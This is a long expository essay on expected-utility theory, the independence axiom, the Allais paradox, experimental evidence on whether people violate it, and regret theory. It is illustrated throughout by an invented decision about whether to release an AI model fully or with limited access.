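# Risky release decisions when decision-makers violate the independence axiom

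## Expected utility, independence and an example of a release decision

Expected-utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how to choose when the results of an action are uncertain. Each possible outcome has a probability, between 0 and 1, and a utility, which measures how good the outcome is to the person choosing. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. A person who follows the theory chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Daniel Bernoulli proposed a rule of this kind in 1738. The theory applies to any decision in which a likely benefit comes with a small chance of disaster, such as whether to release a powerful AI model.

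Much of the dispute about expected utility theory concerns one of its assumptions, the independence axiom. Roughly, if an outcome is equally likely whichever option one takes, it should not affect the choice. Stated this way, the axiom is hard to deny, but many people, including some decision theorists, make choices that conflict with it, and some stand by those choices after learning of the conflict. Their reasons include regret, disappointment, hope and a special fear of the worst case. Decision theorists still disagree about whether someone facing a risky release should act on such reasons or overrule them.

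### The four axioms

Adding up products is not the only way to judge a gamble. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first appeared in 1954, recalls the economists who asked why the range or the variance of the possible results should not count alongside their average. Frank Ramsey had an early answer, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a more influential one in 1947. They started from preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions already chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, which leaves nothing for the range or the variance to add. In the form now usual there are four conditions:

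- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she finds p at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, she finds p at least as good as r.
- Continuity: if she ranks p above q and q above r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good to her as q.
- Independence: for all lotteries p, q and r, and every α strictly between 0 and 1, she finds p at least as good as q if and only if she finds αp + (1−α)r at least as good as αq + (1−α)r.

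The mixture αp + (1−α)r is a lottery that yields p with probability α and r otherwise. Someone whose preferences satisfy all four conditions has a utility function u such that she finds p at least as good as q exactly when Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ), where the xᵢ are the outcomes and pᵢ and qᵢ are their probabilities under p and q. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out that independence is not a separate condition in the 1947 proof and emerged only gradually in the following years. He also notes the tacit assumption that the person treats a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as the same as the single lottery obtained by multiplying out the probabilities.

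Only the zero and unit of the utility function are arbitrary, as with a temperature scale, so we can assign 0 to the worst outcome and 100 to the best. An outcome in between has utility 80 if the person is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. Utilities defined this way summarize what she would choose under risk, so they already reflect her caution about risk.

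The economist Paul Samuelson, who had at first opposed the theory, gave a short argument for independence at a conference in Paris in 1952. Suppose someone prefers p to q and must choose between the two mixtures. With probability 1−α she gets r whichever mixture she chose, so that possibility gives her no reason to favour either. With probability α she gets p from one mixture and q from the other, and she prefers p. She should therefore prefer the mixture that contains p.

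Savage, a statistician, reached a similar condition through the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes that the next presidential election affects its value. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy without waiting for the result. Savage called this the sure-thing principle. He built from it an axiom, P2, about acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. Under P2, states in which two acts give the same outcome cannot affect the choice between them, so replacing that shared outcome with a different shared outcome must leave the preference unchanged. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, distinguish the businessman's informal principle from P2, which it serves to justify, but decision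 theorists commonly use the same name for both.

Independence and the sure-thing principle are closely related but not equivalent. Independence applies to lotteries, which consist only of outcomes and probabilities. The sure-thing principle applies to acts, so it also matters which outcome occurs in which state. According to Mongin, participants in the early debate often overlooked this difference, and one of Savage's best-known arguments depends on it.

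### The release problem

The following example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates for any real system. A developer has finished an AI model and can either release it fully or give limited access to it. Three outcomes are possible. Outcome G, a release that goes well, has utility 100. Outcome M, limited access, which does some good and little harm, has utility 80. Outcome D, a serious accident, has utility 0.

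With probability 0.89, an outside event determines the outcome regardless of what the developer does. In version A, a regulator restricts the model to limited access, which results in M. In version B, a rival's model causes an accident, D, which is stipulated to be exactly as bad as one caused by the developer's own model. If the outside event does not occur, the outcome depends on what the developer does.

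| State | Probability | Full release | Limited access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside event | 0.89 | M in version A, D in version B | M in version A, D in version B |
| No outside event, model safe in wide use | 0.10 | G | M |
| No outside event, model unsafe in wide use | 0.01 | D | M |

In version A, full release has an expected utility of 0.89 × 80 + 0.10 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 81.2. Limited access yields M in every state, so its expected utility is 80. In version B, the expected utility of full release is 0.89 × 0 + 0.10 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 10, and that of limited access is 0.89 × 0 + 0.11 × 80 = 8.8. Both options are much worse in version B, but full release leads by 1.2 in each version. The outside event contributes the same amount to both options, 71.2 in version A and 0 in version B, so it cancels when they are compared. The difference is therefore 0.10 × u(G) + 0.01 × u(D) − 0.11 × u(M)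 = 10 + 0 − 8.8 = 1.2.

The comparison can also start from the 11% of cases in which the developer's choice matters. In those cases, full release gives a 10/11 chance of G and a 1/11 chance of D, while limited access gives M for certain. Full release therefore has an expected utility of 1000/11, or about 90.9. Limited access is better only if M has a higher utility than that, in which case it is better in both versions. A developer who thinks a one-in-eleven chance of a serious accident is far too high, and therefore assigns M a utility of 95, violates no axiom by limiting access in both A and B.

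### Curved utility and sensitivity to risk

That cautious developer is risk-averse in the sense the axioms allow. This kind of risk aversion is usually pictured as a curve relating utility to some quantity such as money. Suppose the outcomes differ only in monetary value: $10 billion for G, $6.4 billion for M and nothing for D. If utility rises with the square root of the sum, M comes out at 80 on the scale from 0 to 100, and the developer should release. If it rises with the fifth root, which gives a much more sharply bent curve, M comes out at about 91.5. Limited access is then better, though only by about 0.06 of a point, and the margin is the same in both versions. Mongin traces this treatment of risk to Milton Friedman and Savage in 1948, and the term "risk aversion" to Jacob Marschak in 1950.

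Whether the curve puts M above or below 90.9, the same option is better in both versions, and if M is exactly 90.9 the developer is indifferent in both. No curve can therefore make limited access better in A and full release better in B. A developer with those two preferences is sensitive to risk in a different sense. The value they place on a given chance of G or D depends on what else might happen under the same option, and independence rules out that dependence.

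The difference is easiest to see when the prizes are themselves amounts of utility. *REU maximizers choose dominated options* gives an example. REU stands for risk-weighted expected utility, a rival to expected utility under which worse outcomes can count for more. In the example, a character named Rhoda compares acts whose payoffs depend on a lottery ticket. One act yields 1,000 units of utility on tickets 1 to 11. Another yields nothing on ticket 1 and 2,000 units on tickets 2 to 11. Rhoda's preferences violate the sure-thing principle, and a curved utility function can't explain them because the payoffs are already utilities.

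### Allais's problem

Suppose the developer limits access in version A and releases fully in version B. The developer might limit access in version A because doing so rules out an accident, whereas full release would introduce a risk of one. In version B, an accident has a probability of 89% with limited access and 90% with full release. The developer might explain, "The accident may well happen anyway, so we may as well keep the chance of a good result." This explanation has some appeal, but in both versions full release adds one percentage point to the probability of D and ten to the probability of G.

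The French economist Maurice Allais devised this pattern in 1952 and published it in 1953. His outcomes were sums of money, in millions of francs:

| | Cautious option | Bold option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 for certain | 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with 0.89, 0 with 0.01 |
| Second choice | 100 with probability 0.11, 0 with 0.89 | 500 with probability 0.10, 0 with 0.90 |

Replacing 500 with G, 100 with M and 0 with D turns the first choice into version A and the second into version B. Allais claimed that very prudent people take the cautious option in the first choice and the bold option in the second, and experimenters have since found many who do. The first preference requires u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0), which simplifies to 0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0). The second requires 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0) < 0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0), which simplifies to 0.11u(100)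 < 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0). The two simplified inequalities contradict each other whatever the utilities are.

A less famous example from the same Paris conference is closer to a release decision, because its worst outcome is a catastrophe rather than winning nothing. Georges Morlat, another French critic of the theory, asked people to imagine choosing between a 1% risk of the guillotine with modest winnings otherwise and a 2% risk with an even chance of a million francs. In a second pair, the risks were 49% and 50%. Many people he thought reasonable chose the lower risk in the first pair and the chance of a million francs in the second, where, Morlat said, the risks of death seem very similar. As in Allais's problem, the pairs differ only in an outcome common to both options. However, no option in Morlat's problem is free of risk, so a preference for complete certainty cannot be the whole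 explanation.

### The exchange between Savage and Allais

Whether such choices count against expected utility depends on what the theory is for. A descriptive theory describes how people choose, a normative theory describes how an ideally rational agent would choose, and a prescriptive theory identifies advice that helps real people choose better. Savage distinguished descriptive and normative readings of his axioms, compared them to the use of logic as a rough psychology of belief and as a standard of consistency, and said that he was interested in the normative reading. Allais was too, and he used his problem to ask whether a rational person must obey independence. On Mongin's reading of the conference proceedings, hardly anyone there defended expected utility as a description, although later textbooks treat Allais's problem as an experimental refutation. Samuelson called the theory "rather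 insignificant" for explaining real behaviour and defended it as a norm.

Allais put the two choices to Savage over a lunch break in Paris, where Savage had come to present his axioms. Savage picked the cautious option in the first and the bold option in the second, which violated his own theory. In his book, Savage admits that he still feels drawn to those answers, then explains why he gave one of them up. He treats the choices as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, the cautious option pays $500,000 (Savage's substitute for 100 million francs) on every ticket. The bold option pays nothing on ticket 1, $2.5 million on tickets 2 to 11 and $500,000 on tickets 12 to 100. The second choice is the same, except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under both options. If one of those 89 tickets comes up, it makes no difference which option Savage chose. If one of the first eleven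 comes up, both choices are between a certain $500,000 and a ten in eleven chance of $2.5 million. Savage found that he preferred the certain $500,000, so he kept his first answer, reversed his second, and concluded that he had "corrected an error".

He compared the error to one that involves no uncertainty. A buyer has chosen a car that costs $2,134.56. A radio would bring the bill to $2,228.41, and he is inclined to add one because the extra looks trifling next to the price of the car. Then he imagines already owning the car and realizes that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. In much the same way, one percentage point of accident risk looks trifling next to 89.

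The strength of the ticket argument is open to question. Ole Hagen, a follower of Allais, noticed that the bold option in the second choice could instead pay its $2.5 million on tickets 91 to 100. The probabilities would stay the same, but removing the tickets on which the options agree would no longer leave the same pair in both choices. Mongin calls Savage's reasoning specious for this reason, which seems too harsh. Savage needs only the further premise that it does not matter which tickets carry a prize as long as the probabilities are equal. Allais stated his gambles in probabilities alone, so he had little basis for rejecting that premise. The release problem avoids the difficulty because its description specifies the outcome in each state.

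Dietrich and colleagues observe that, in the same passage, Savage's preference changed when he looked at the tickets and asked himself what he wanted if one of the first eleven came up, not because he reasoned that rationality demands P2. Someone else might ask the same question and find their preference unchanged. Savage allowed for this, writing that anyone who holds on to such preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle.

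As Mongin reconstructs his case, Allais had two reasons for holding on to them. The first is security. A prudent person may give great weight to a good result that is certain, and use a bolder criterion when neither option is safe. The second is that chances can complement one another. The value of eleven chances in 100 of winning 100 million francs depends on whether the other 89 also bring 100 million or bring nothing, so one cannot value the eleven in isolation. The second reason applies more widely, since it covers cases like Morlat's in which nothing is certain. Allais also used it to answer Samuelson, who argued for independence by considering the choice as it will appear once part of the uncertainty is gone. The person chooses before then, while all the possibilities are still open, and Allais held that the way they combine is part of what she is choosing.

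Allais also offered a deliberately minimal definition of rationality under risk. A rational person has an ordered set of preferences, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and never prefers an option that, for every level of outcome, gives a lower chance of doing at least that well. The developer who limits access in A and releases in B breaks none of these rules, so calling that developer irrational requires treating independence itself as a requirement of rationality. Mongin seems right that Allais's two reasons give someone grounds for making the paradoxical choices but do not show that a person who follows expected utility is making a mistake.

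### Correct, count or change the rule

There are three main proposals for handling preferences like the developer's. The first is to correct them, as Savage corrected his. The axiom alone does not determine which of the two choices to change. Savage chose the cautious option in both because, on reflection, he wanted the gift. The developer's utilities instead favor the risky option, since M's utility is 80, well short of 90.9. The corrected policy is therefore full release in version A as well as in version B.

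The second proposal is to include whatever moved the developer in the outcomes. If an accident that one could certainly have avoided is worse to live with than an accident that was likely in any case, then D is not the same outcome in the two versions, and the contradiction disappears. In Savage's example, a flier who risks his life in a stunt, apparently for nothing, seems to violate the theory until we learn that he has a real need to convince his colleagues of his courage. This explanation is less convincing if he only needs to prove his courage to himself. Enough reinterpretation makes the theory compatible with any behaviour, and Savage doubted that anyone could give a firm rule for when to stop.

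The third proposal, which follows from Allais's argument, is to change the decision rule. The developer keeps both choices and gives up independence, adopting a rule such as one that weights the worst outcomes by more than their probability. Limited access in A and full release in B can then both be right with M still at 80.

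## How often people violate independence, and whether they mean to

Allais had little data on how people answer his problem. Whether to correct the developer's preferences or respect them depends partly on such data. If people violate independence only when careless or confused, correcting them seems to help them. If they keep their choices after seeing the conflict with independence, it is harder to call those choices errors.

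### Kahneman and Tversky's problem

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the best-known evidence in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked 95 people to make two hypothetical choices. In the first, 80% chose 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain over an 80% chance of 4,000. In the second, 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000.

The second pair mixes each option in the first with a three-in-four chance of nothing, which divides both chances of winning by four. Independence therefore requires the same choice in both pairs. With u(0) = 0, the first majority preference requires u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). The second requires 0.25u(3,000) < 0.2u(4,000), which simplifies to u(3,000) < 0.8u(4,000), so no utility function satisfies both. Since 80% and 65% add up to 145%, at least 45% of the respondents must have held both preferences. The exact share is unknown because,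 as *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) reports, the raw data are lost.

Economists call this pattern the common-ratio effect and the pattern in Allais's original problem the common-consequence effect. Both can arise in the release problem. If the developer knew that no outside event would occur, the choice would be between M for certain and a 10/11 chance of G. Version B multiplies both probabilities by 0.11, and the result is otherwise D. A developer who would limit access in the first case but release fully in version B shows the common-ratio effect.

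### How often experiments find the pattern

The Allais paradox and the common-ratio effect are common but far from universal. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". The Allais pattern was significantly more frequent than its reverse in 38 experiments, the reverse was more frequent in 16, and the other 27 showed no systematic violation. The common-ratio effect was somewhat more common. In a companion review of 143 designs by Blavatskyy and colleagues, it appeared in 85, was absent in 43 and reversed in 15.

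The comparison with the reverse pattern matters because careless answers will sometimes violate independence too, and should do so in both directions. In the release problem, the reverse pattern is full release in version A and limited access in version B.

How often people show the Allais pattern depends heavily on how the experimenter sets up the problem. Allais's bold option replaces an 11% chance of the middle prize with a 10% chance of the best prize and a 1% chance of nothing. When experimenters split the probability more evenly between best and worst, the reverse pattern is often more common. In the most extreme experiment that Blavatskyy and colleagues list, 56% of participants showed the reverse pattern and 3% the Allais pattern. The Allais pattern is more likely when the prizes are large and when the middle prize is close to the best one. It also seems more likely when the payoffs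 are imaginary, although that estimate is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities among experiments in the same article.

The wording of the options also matters. Describing them as plain lists of outcomes and probabilities, instead of as frequencies or gambles in several steps, raises the probability of the Allais pattern by about 13.5 percentage points. The difference was larger in the economist John Conlisk's 1989 data, which the review includes. In his basic version, with imaginary millions of dollars at stake, 44% of people showed the Allais pattern and 7% the reverse. In a version that broke the gambles into three steps, 11% showed the Allais pattern and 17% the reverse. This gives some support to Savage, whose tickets also separate the common outcome from the rest. The support is not decisive, because such a layout may also encourage people to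 ignore the common outcome, and whether they should ignore it is the point in dispute.

It is therefore hard to predict how often people would violate independence in the release problem. The stakes are large and the probabilities are split as unevenly as in Allais's problem, which should make the Allais pattern more common. But presenting the options in a table of states should make it less common.

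### Noise

Some of these violations may be mistakes rather than signs of a stable preference. People are more likely to make mistakes when two options are close in value. In a common-ratio problem, dividing the chances of winning by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so people are more likely to make a mistake in the second choice than in the first.

An invented example shows how large the effect of random error can be. Suppose everyone in a group follows expected utility, with u(4,000) = 100 and u(3,000) = 85. A certain 3,000 then has an expected utility of 85, and an 80% chance of 4,000 has one of 80. Dividing both probabilities by four reduces these to 21.25 and 20. Suppose also that each person misjudges the difference between the options by a random amount, drawn independently for each choice from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5.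 About 84% will take the certain sum in the first choice, but only about 60% will take the 3,000 option in the second. Roughly 34% of the group will show the common-ratio pattern and 10% the reverse, although nobody's preferences violate independence.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, concluded that one can conclude little from existing choice data without strong assumptions about noise. Instead of having participants choose between two options, they asked what amount would make them indifferent between the two, once for the original pair and once for the scaled-down pair. Under common assumptions about noise, errors in these amounts do not bias the comparison. In an online experiment with 900 participants, they found no evidence of a systematic common-ratio preference.

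That result has drawn two kinds of objection. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that valuation tests are themselves biased and have little predictive power under standard expected-utility assumptions. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, object that the stakes were low, since no prize exceeded $54 and the average payment that depended on a participant's answers was $1.51. They add that the usual way of rewarding honest valuations, in which the experimenter draws one price from a list, makes a certain payment uncertain and so removes the certainty that may attract people to it.

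Noise seems able to explain a good part of the asymmetry between the two patterns. It explains Kahneman and Tversky's result less well, where the majority changed sides. In a group of identical people, errors like those in the example move the second choice towards an even split but not past it.

Later results from the valuation method are more complicated. According to a Caltech seminar abstract for an earlier version of the same team's follow-up work, they found small but significant common-ratio preferences and systematic common-consequence preferences in the reverse direction. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan et al., 2026) reports regularities that none of the prominent alternatives to expected utility can explain. If these findings are right, people do violate independence, but often not in the way that Allais expected and that those alternatives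 were designed to allow.

### Complexity

Noise makes choices erratic, but complexity could push them in a consistent direction if people find lotteries hard to evaluate and use rough shortcuts. Ryan Oprea tested this in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024). He described each lottery as 100 boxes containing money, one of which the computer would open at random. Each lottery had a "deterministic mirror", which had the same boxes but paid their average. If ten boxes hold $25 and the rest are empty, the lottery pays $25 with a 10% chance, and the mirror pays $2.50 for certain. The mirror has no risk, so any valuation other than $2.50 is a mistake.

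Oprea's participants made the same kinds of error with mirrors as with lotteries, often to the same degree. They valued a mirror with a few full boxes too highly and one with many full boxes too little, as if they were distorting probabilities, although mirrors involve none. Those who did this most with mirrors also tended to do it most with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what economists take for risk preference is a response to complexity. His tasks did not include Allais's pairs, but his results are relevant to independence because Kahneman and Tversky explained both effects partly by distorted probabilities.

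Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues objected in a 2025 comment that most participants had answered at least one comprehension question wrongly and may have taken the mirrors for lotteries. Among those who made no such errors, they found that the usual anomalies persisted for lotteries but largely disappeared for mirrors. The objection seems to weaken Oprea's conclusion considerably, because someone who thinks a mirror is a lottery is not making a mistake about a riskless payment. That would be so even if, as one might reply, trouble with the questions is itself a sign of complexity and excluding these participants removes the ones most affected.

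Even if people behave the same way in a riskless task where the behaviour is plainly wrong, they might have a good reason for it when there is risk. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of detecting poor choices: inferring them from behaviour in riskless tasks, documenting specific misconceptions, and asking people how confident they are. In their experiments on risky choice, the three methods identified different choices as improvable and had conflicting implications about which risk preferences are legitimate.

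### Whether people stand by their violations

A more direct approach is to show people the conflict and let them choose again, as Savage did with himself. Paul Slovic and Tversky tried this in 1974 with 29 people and no real payment, giving them arguments for and against the sure-thing principle. Humphrey and Kruse repeated the study in 2024 with real payments and a much larger sample. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in both studies systematically violated the principle only after reading the arguments. Humphrey and Kruse reported in 2025 that participants often keep their choices after reading statements that challenge those choices. If these results are right, hearing the case for the principle does not generally persuade people to accept it.

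Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a different design. They first stated the axioms in general terms as "decision rules" and asked participants which ones they wanted their choices to follow. Between 82% and 90% endorsed each of the standard axioms. The participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had broken a rule they endorsed could change their choices, their endorsement or both. Far more people changed their choices to fit the rule than gave up the rule. Herweg and colleagues put the ratio at almost three to one in the 2024 version of their paper and nearly four to one in the latest version.

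Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) suspected that this design favoured the axioms. An experimenter who presents a simple rule as a rule is in effect arguing for it, and nobody gave the participants an argument against it, such as wanting to avoid regret. Nielsen and Rehbeck had also mixed the standard axioms with their opposites and meaningless rules, which may have made the standard ones look better. Yet Benjamin and colleagues' own study gives independence some support. Without mentioning the axiom, they asked people to choose between simple lotteries and between equivalent multi-stage lotteries, then showed them both sets of choices together. On average, people revised their choices towards what independence requires.

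Framing probably explains much of the disagreement. People tend to side with the axiom if they first see it as a general rule, but often do not if they first see arguments about a particular gamble. It is not obvious that either order is neutral.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in the latest version of *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, tried to remove the features that critics had blamed. They used only standard axioms, called them "choice assistants", and let all participants reconsider everything, including those who had rejected an axiom at the start. The main sample was 237 people, mostly undergraduates, at a laboratory in Bonn. Each participant said whether she wanted an axiom to choose for her and made 20 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to €60. She then saw the axiom next to her choices and could change those choices or her decision about the axiom.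 Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if she finally endorsed the axiom and obeyed it. They counted it as intentional if she broke the axiom again in her final choices and did not endorse it.

They tested four axioms, but not von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. The closest was branch independence, which, like Savage's P2, rules out a preference that changes between versions A and B of the release problem. Another was consistency, the extra premise Savage needed against Hagen, which requires people to treat lotteries with the same probabilities alike. The other two were transitivity and first-order stochastic dominance, which rules out choosing a lottery with plainly worse chances. Allais accepted this last rule.

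| Axiom | Endorsed at the start | Violated at least once in the first choices | Intentional, as a share of clear cases | The same share among people who first endorsed the axiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 83% | 52% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 54% | 40% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 40% | 91% | 63% |

Across the four axioms, about 70% of the clear cases of violation were intentional. Each of the 948 cases pairs one participant with one axiom, so this is not a percentage of people. It excludes the 59% of cases in which the participant never violated the axiom and the 16% that were too ambiguous to classify. In the ambiguous cases, participants changed their choices to fit an axiom they did not endorse, obeyed it at first and broke it later, or endorsed it but kept breaking it. If the ambiguous cases are included,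 about 43% of all cases with a violation were clearly intentional and 19% were clearly mistakes.

Herweg and colleagues report that 52% of participants reject at least one axiom intentionally, but this applies only to the roughly 45% whom they could classify. The people they left out include anyone who made a mistake about one axiom and broke another on purpose. Those classified as intentional violators make up about 23% of all 237 participants.

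"Intentional" may also be too strong a word. A participant who declined to let an axiom choose for her may have just wanted to choose for herself. In 90% of cases people never changed their minds about an axiom, so some of the persistence could be fatigue. Herweg and colleagues answer that people who intentionally violated an axiom changed their view of it more often than people who made mistakes (29% against 3%). The larger problem is that people who endorsed an axiom at the start violated it about as often as people who did not (41% against 39%), so a view about the axioms does not seem to have guided their first choices.

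Part of the gap with Nielsen and Rehbeck arises because they studied only people who had endorsed an axiom. The last column of the table applies the same restriction, which lowers the intentional share by about 30 percentage points for every axiom. For branch independence it is still 63%, although with so few cases this is not significantly different from an even split. Herweg and colleagues also ran the experiment on another 112 people with Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer display, which lists payoffs and probabilities without showing which outcomes occur together. Violations of dominance disappeared, but 87% of the clear violations of branch independence were still intentional. There is therefore good evidence that violations of dominance are mistakes, but only weak evidence that violations of branch independence, the axiom that matters most here, are mistakes too.

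### Experts and large stakes

Students choosing for small sums are a poor model of a board deciding on a release. Blavatskyy and colleagues' two reviews include a few experiments on people with more relevant experience, each with students for comparison. The shares below come from the reviews' data.

| Participants | Problem and top prize | Allais or common-ratio pattern | Reverse pattern | Consistent with expected utility |
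|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 traders | Allais, about $12 | 13% | 17% | 70% |
| 30 students | Allais, about $12 | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| 46 members of parliament | Common ratio, €40 | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| 102 students | Common ratio, €40 | 36% | 8% | 56% |
| 32 politicians | Common ratio, imaginary €30 million | 22% | 9% | 69% |
| 308 students | Common ratio, imaginary €30 million | 28% | 22% | 50% |

The professionals violate expected utility less often than the students, and none of the three professional groups shows a statistically significant excess of the usual pattern over its reverse. The samples are small, though, and about a third of the professionals still violate the theory. There is less evidence on groups. Blavatskyy and colleagues excluded their data on couples deciding together so they could focus on individuals.

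Gneezy and colleagues found that deviations from expected utility increased with the stakes among 955 students in Nairobi. Allais had expected this, whereas many economists have assumed that people would follow expected utility if enough money were at stake. The low-stakes prizes were 100 and 500 Kenyan shillings, and the high-stakes prizes were 10,000 and 50,000. The largest prize, about $400, was worth four or five months of a typical participant's income. Participants playing for real money faced only one of Allais's two choices, because paying for one of several choices at random would have made the certain option uncertain. The experimenters could therefore compare groups but not identify which individuals violated independence. Choices with imaginary high stakes predicted choices with real high stakes better than choices with real low stakes did.

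The last finding matters because nobody can run an experiment with a real catastrophe, so evidence about how people choose when facing one has to come from imagined stakes. But the finding comes from one problem in one setting, and Fitzgerald, an economist at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, warns that research on hypothetical stakes does not justify giving up real ones in most experiments. The results of the two reviews also differ on the size of real stakes. Larger real prizes go with more violations of Allais's kind but, if anything, fewer of the common-ratio kind, though the latter relationship is not significant once the analysis accounts for similarities among experiments in the same country.

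Low violation rates at small stakes give little reassurance. Under expected utility, with u(0) = 0, the bold option in Allais's problem is better whenever the top prize has more than 1.1 times the utility of the middle prize. The top prize is five times as large, and when the prizes are only a few dollars, it probably has nearly five times the utility for most people. Someone could care a great deal about certainty and still take the bold option twice, which was the most common pair of answers in the Allais experiments. Such a person obeys independence in the data without having faced a choice that tests it. As the sums grow, the ratio of utilities falls and the two options become closer in value. In the release problem, G has only 1.25 times the utility of M, so a modest attachment to certainty could be enough to change the choice in version A.

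The experiments are weaker evidence about decisions that risk a catastrophe. In nearly all of them, the worst outcome is going home with nothing extra, the participant alone bears the result, and the experimenter states the probabilities. A serious accident is a loss, it falls mostly on other people, and nobody knows its probability to within a percentage point. Blavatskyy and colleagues suggest that if large payoffs encourage the Allais pattern, people who make real decisions with large stakes are more likely to show it. That is a reasonable guess about the direction of the effect, but experiments with small sums give no basis for estimating how many decision-makers would violate independence when the worst outcome is a disaster.

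## Regret

Regret is one common explanation for violations of independence. An accident after a full release may be especially hard to bear for a developer who knows that limited access would have prevented it, and the developer may give up something to avoid that position. When economists formalized this idea, however, it explained limiting access in version A of the release problem and releasing fully in version B only under a condition that the release problem does not meet. Informally, regret still seems like a good reason for those choices, because an accident is likely anyway in version B.

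### Felt regret, opportunity loss and blame

Felt regret is the pain of believing that another available option would have turned out better. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, described it as a sense of loss a person may have on learning how the alternatives turned out. Opportunity loss is the difference between the best result available in a given state of the world and the result obtained. Statisticians also call this regret, but it implies no feeling. Blame is other people's disapproval of the choice.

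Opportunity loss, regret and blame can occur separately. Suppose the developer limits access to a model that would have been safe in wide use. The opportunity loss is 20, the difference between G and M, even if nobody finds out that the model was safe. The developer feels regret only on learning or suspecting that it was. Outsiders may not blame the developer, since they cannot easily see the benefits that wide release would have brought. Officials who fear blame so have a reason for caution that is separate from regret.

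People are also bad at predicting how much regret they will feel. In a 2004 study by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, commuters expected to feel more regret over missing a train by one minute than by five. Commuters who had actually missed a train felt about the same regret in both cases, and less than the others had predicted. The result gives some reason to doubt a developer's forecast of how much it would regret a serious accident, although a missed train is a poor model of one.

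### The theory of 1982

Bell published a theory of choice based on felt regret in 1982, and the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar one in the same year. The theory compares two options, A and B, one state of the world at a time. In each state s, one subtracts the value of B's outcome from the value of A's, applies a function Q to the difference, and multiplies by the probability of the state. The person chooses A over B if the sum is positive:

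Σ pₛ Q(v(aₛ) − v(bₛ)) > 0

Here v measures how good an outcome is in itself, regardless of what another option would have produced. The function Q satisfies Q(−x) = −Q(x), so an advantage for A in one state exactly cancels an equal disadvantage in an equally likely state. If Q(x) = x, the sum is the difference between the two options' expected values of v, and the theory reduces to expected utility.

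The theory departs from expected utility when Q is convex for gains, meaning that it rises more than proportionally. One large difference then counts for more than several small ones with the same total. Loomes and Sugden call this regret aversion. For example, if Q(x) = x² for positive x, a difference of 80 counts sixteen times as much as a difference of 20, though it is only four times as large.

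### Regret in the release problem

For this calculation, let v(G) = 100, v(M) = 80 and v(D) = 0, and let Q(x) = x² for positive x. In version A, comparing full release with limited access gives the following.

| State | Probability | Difference in value | Q | Probability × Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside event | 0.89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No outside event, model safe in wide use | 0.10 | +20 | +400 | +40 |
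| No outside event, model unsafe in wide use | 0.01 | −80 | −6,400 | −64 |

The sum is −24, so the developer limits access. Without regret aversion, full release would come out ahead by 1.2, as before. It would also come out ahead with moderate regret aversion. If Q is a power of the difference, limited access comes out ahead only when the exponent exceeds about 1.66.

Version B has the same table. The rival's accident would have happened whatever the developer chose, so the developer has nothing to regret about it, and the difference in the shared state is still zero. The sum is again −24, so the developer limits access again. Regret therefore gives the developer a reason for caution in version A but no reason to choose differently in version B.

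The answer for version B changes if the risks of the two options are independent, meaning that the result under one option gives no information about the result under the other. Full release gives a 10% chance of G and a 90% chance of D, and limited access gives an 11% chance of M and an 89% chance of D. The possible pairs of outcomes are as follows.

| Full release | Limited access | Probability | Q | Probability × Q |
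|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | M | 0.011 | +400 | +4.4 |
| G | D | 0.089 | +10,000 | +890.0 |
| D | M | 0.099 | −6,400 | −633.6 |
| D | D | 0.801 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is +260.8, which favours full release. It is positive because of the second row, where the developer limits access, suffers an accident, and would have got the best outcome by releasing. This case cannot arise when both options share the outside event. In version A, limited access yields M for certain, so making the risks independent changes nothing and the sum stays at −24. Regret therefore produces limited access in A and full release in B when the risks are independent.

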